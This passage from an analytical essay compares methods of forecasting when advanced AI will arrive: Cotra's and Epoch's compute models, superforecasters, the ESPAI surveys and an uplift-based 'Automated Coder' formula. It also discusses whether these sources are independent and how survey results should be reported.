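The extrapolation models show the same pattern as the surveys, on a smaller scale. Ajeya Cotra's model uses comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and then estimates when a developer could afford that much. Convergence Analysis found that even substantial changes to the model's assumptions barely changed its median year of about 2050, yet Epoch's model gives 2033.

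Instead of biology, Epoch's model uses the length of text an AI would have to write before an ideal judge could tell it from a human's work, and sets the target at the length of a scientific paper. It then uses measured relationships between computation and language-model performance to estimate the computation needed to reach that length. The rest of the model works much like Cotra's, with projections of spending, hardware and better algorithms. The two models therefore share the assumption that more computation keeps producing more capable AI. Agreement between them could have been Wimsatt's pseudo-robustness, but their estimates differ by 17 years despite the shared assumption.

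Cotra's median is also less stable when other people change her inputs than when she varies them herself. Hadshar replaces some of those inputs with superforecasters' views but keeps Cotra's estimate of the computation required. The chance that a developer can afford that computation by 2050 then falls from about 46% to 20%. It rises to about 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, so linear interpolation puts the 50% point in the late 2080s, more than thirty years after Cotra's date.

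The superforecasters' direct estimate for AGI by 2050 was 20.5%, almost the same as that 20%, which came from a model of computing costs. The two estimates are for different events, which weakens the match as evidence that these forecasters had a coherent view. The same people also made both estimates, so a mistaken belief about the pace of progress could lower both.

The newest models aim at nearer events. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They had previously relied on the length of coding task that AI can complete, but found it unclear what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. Their favourite replacement is uplift, the factor $u$ by which AI speeds up a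 company's engineers. If $u-1$ doubles every $d$ years, the time until uplift reaches the necessary level $u^*$ is

$$d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

where $u_0$ is the uplift today. Suppose, purely for illustration, that engineers now work twice as fast and $u-1$ doubles every year. If an Automated Coder corresponds to a ninefold speed-up, it is three years away, and if it corresponds to a 33-fold one, it is five. With a doubling time of two years, these become six and ten.

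Lifland and colleagues also tried company revenue as an input. They report that their dates became only slightly earlier and that they feel somewhat more confident because the modelling and evidence have improved. Using several measurements to set one model's threshold is better than using one, but it checks only that threshold, since the rest of the model stays the same. An Automated Coder could also exist years before HLMI, because it doesn't have to do physical work or any job outside software.

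### How separate are the sources?

Convergence Analysis notes that most of the median forecasts in its 2024 review put AI's arrival 10 to 40 years away, a fairly narrow range given that some people expect it to take centuries. It also cautions that forecasters may copy each other, which economists call an information cascade. If they do, a second matching forecast adds little to the first.

The tournament teams' written records show forecasters drawing on the other estimates. One team's summary of its discussion cited Cotra's newer and earlier dates, the Metaculus forecasts and the AI Impacts survey, including its date of 2059. The records also include an argument that it "may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who have studied the question, with Cotra and Metaculus named among others. A reader who treats the survey, the platform, the model and the superforecasters as four independent sources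 is therefore partly counting the same estimates several times.

Convergence Analysis also discusses "Platt's Law", the observation that for decades people have predicted that advanced AI is about 30 years away. More than a third of the specific medians in its review were 20 to 40 years away when people gave them. If forecasters find 30 years a comfortable answer, different groups will agree for that reason alone. ESPAI doesn't fit this pattern very well, because its predicted wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years, whereas a habit of answering "30" would have kept the wait roughly constant.

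Agreement between methods may be only weak evidence that their date is right. In 2022, the ESPAI median for HLMI and the tournament superforecasters' median for a system that passes the four tests were both 2060, although the two groups used different procedures to forecast different events. Within little more than a year, the ESPAI date had moved to 2047. The superforecasters on the institute's newer panel now also give 2047, but for a third definition and on the condition that AGI arrives this century. If something like ChatGPT surprised both groups, no one could have foreseen it from their earlier agreement.

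When sources with different inputs disagree, the spread suggests that reasonable people who look at different evidence can be decades apart. After allowing for differences in definitions, the spread also puts a rough lower limit on how wrong some of them must be, but it doesn't show which of them are wrong. Superforecasters have excellent records on questions that resolve within a few years, but the institute points out that they have no record over long horizons.

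### How to report the result

Adamczewski recommends summarizing the survey by the years with a 20% and an 80% chance, together with the range of individual answers. He advises against giving only the year with a 50% chance, if that can be avoided. In his pooled forecast, researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. He adds that one can round these years to 2050 and 2100 without losing anything important.

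Two points on a forecast's probability curve show how spread out the forecast is, which the median alone does not. A forecast with a 20% chance by 2045 and an 80% chance by 2050 could have the same median as the 2023 HLMI curve, whose 20% and 80% years are 79 years apart. Someone deciding what to prepare for this decade needs the early part of the curve far more than the middle.

The merging formulas agree best at 50% and usually diverge towards the ends, so the 20% and 80% years that Adamczewski recommends depend more on the formula than the median does. His advice is still sound, because a somewhat uncertain description of the spread is better than none. But anyone who quotes those years should also say how the analyst merged the answers, or give the years from two formulas.

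A single median year per survey round makes it easy to see that ESPAI respondents' expectations have moved earlier, as long as the definition and the formula stay the same.

Adamczewski argues for pooling HLMI and FAOL into one headline forecast, which isn't the same as one headline year. Of the seven citing articles that gave a timing result, six reported only HLMI. The sample is small, but it is hard to argue that publishing both dates has led readers to use both.

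Convergence Analysis prefers HLMI and gives FAOL little weight because it thinks respondents may have read "full automation" as machines actually replacing workers, and because it considers HLMI already demanding enough to count as transformative AI. This argument is open to dispute, but readers can assess it only if they see both dates. A pooled curve would hide the choice between them. Portfolio's account of the newest round gives both dates, the 56-year gap between them and the authors' uncertainty about its cause in a few sentences, which suggests that even a short news report has room for all three.

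The question itself belongs in the report too, in words an outsider can follow. For the 2023 round, a fair short version might be:

In October 2023, AI researchers forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Averaging their probabilities gives a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. When the question was about every occupation instead, those years were 2051 and 2843. Individual researchers disagreed widely. Of those who gave a probability that machines could do every task within 20 years, about one in seven said 4% or less and about as many said 75% or more.
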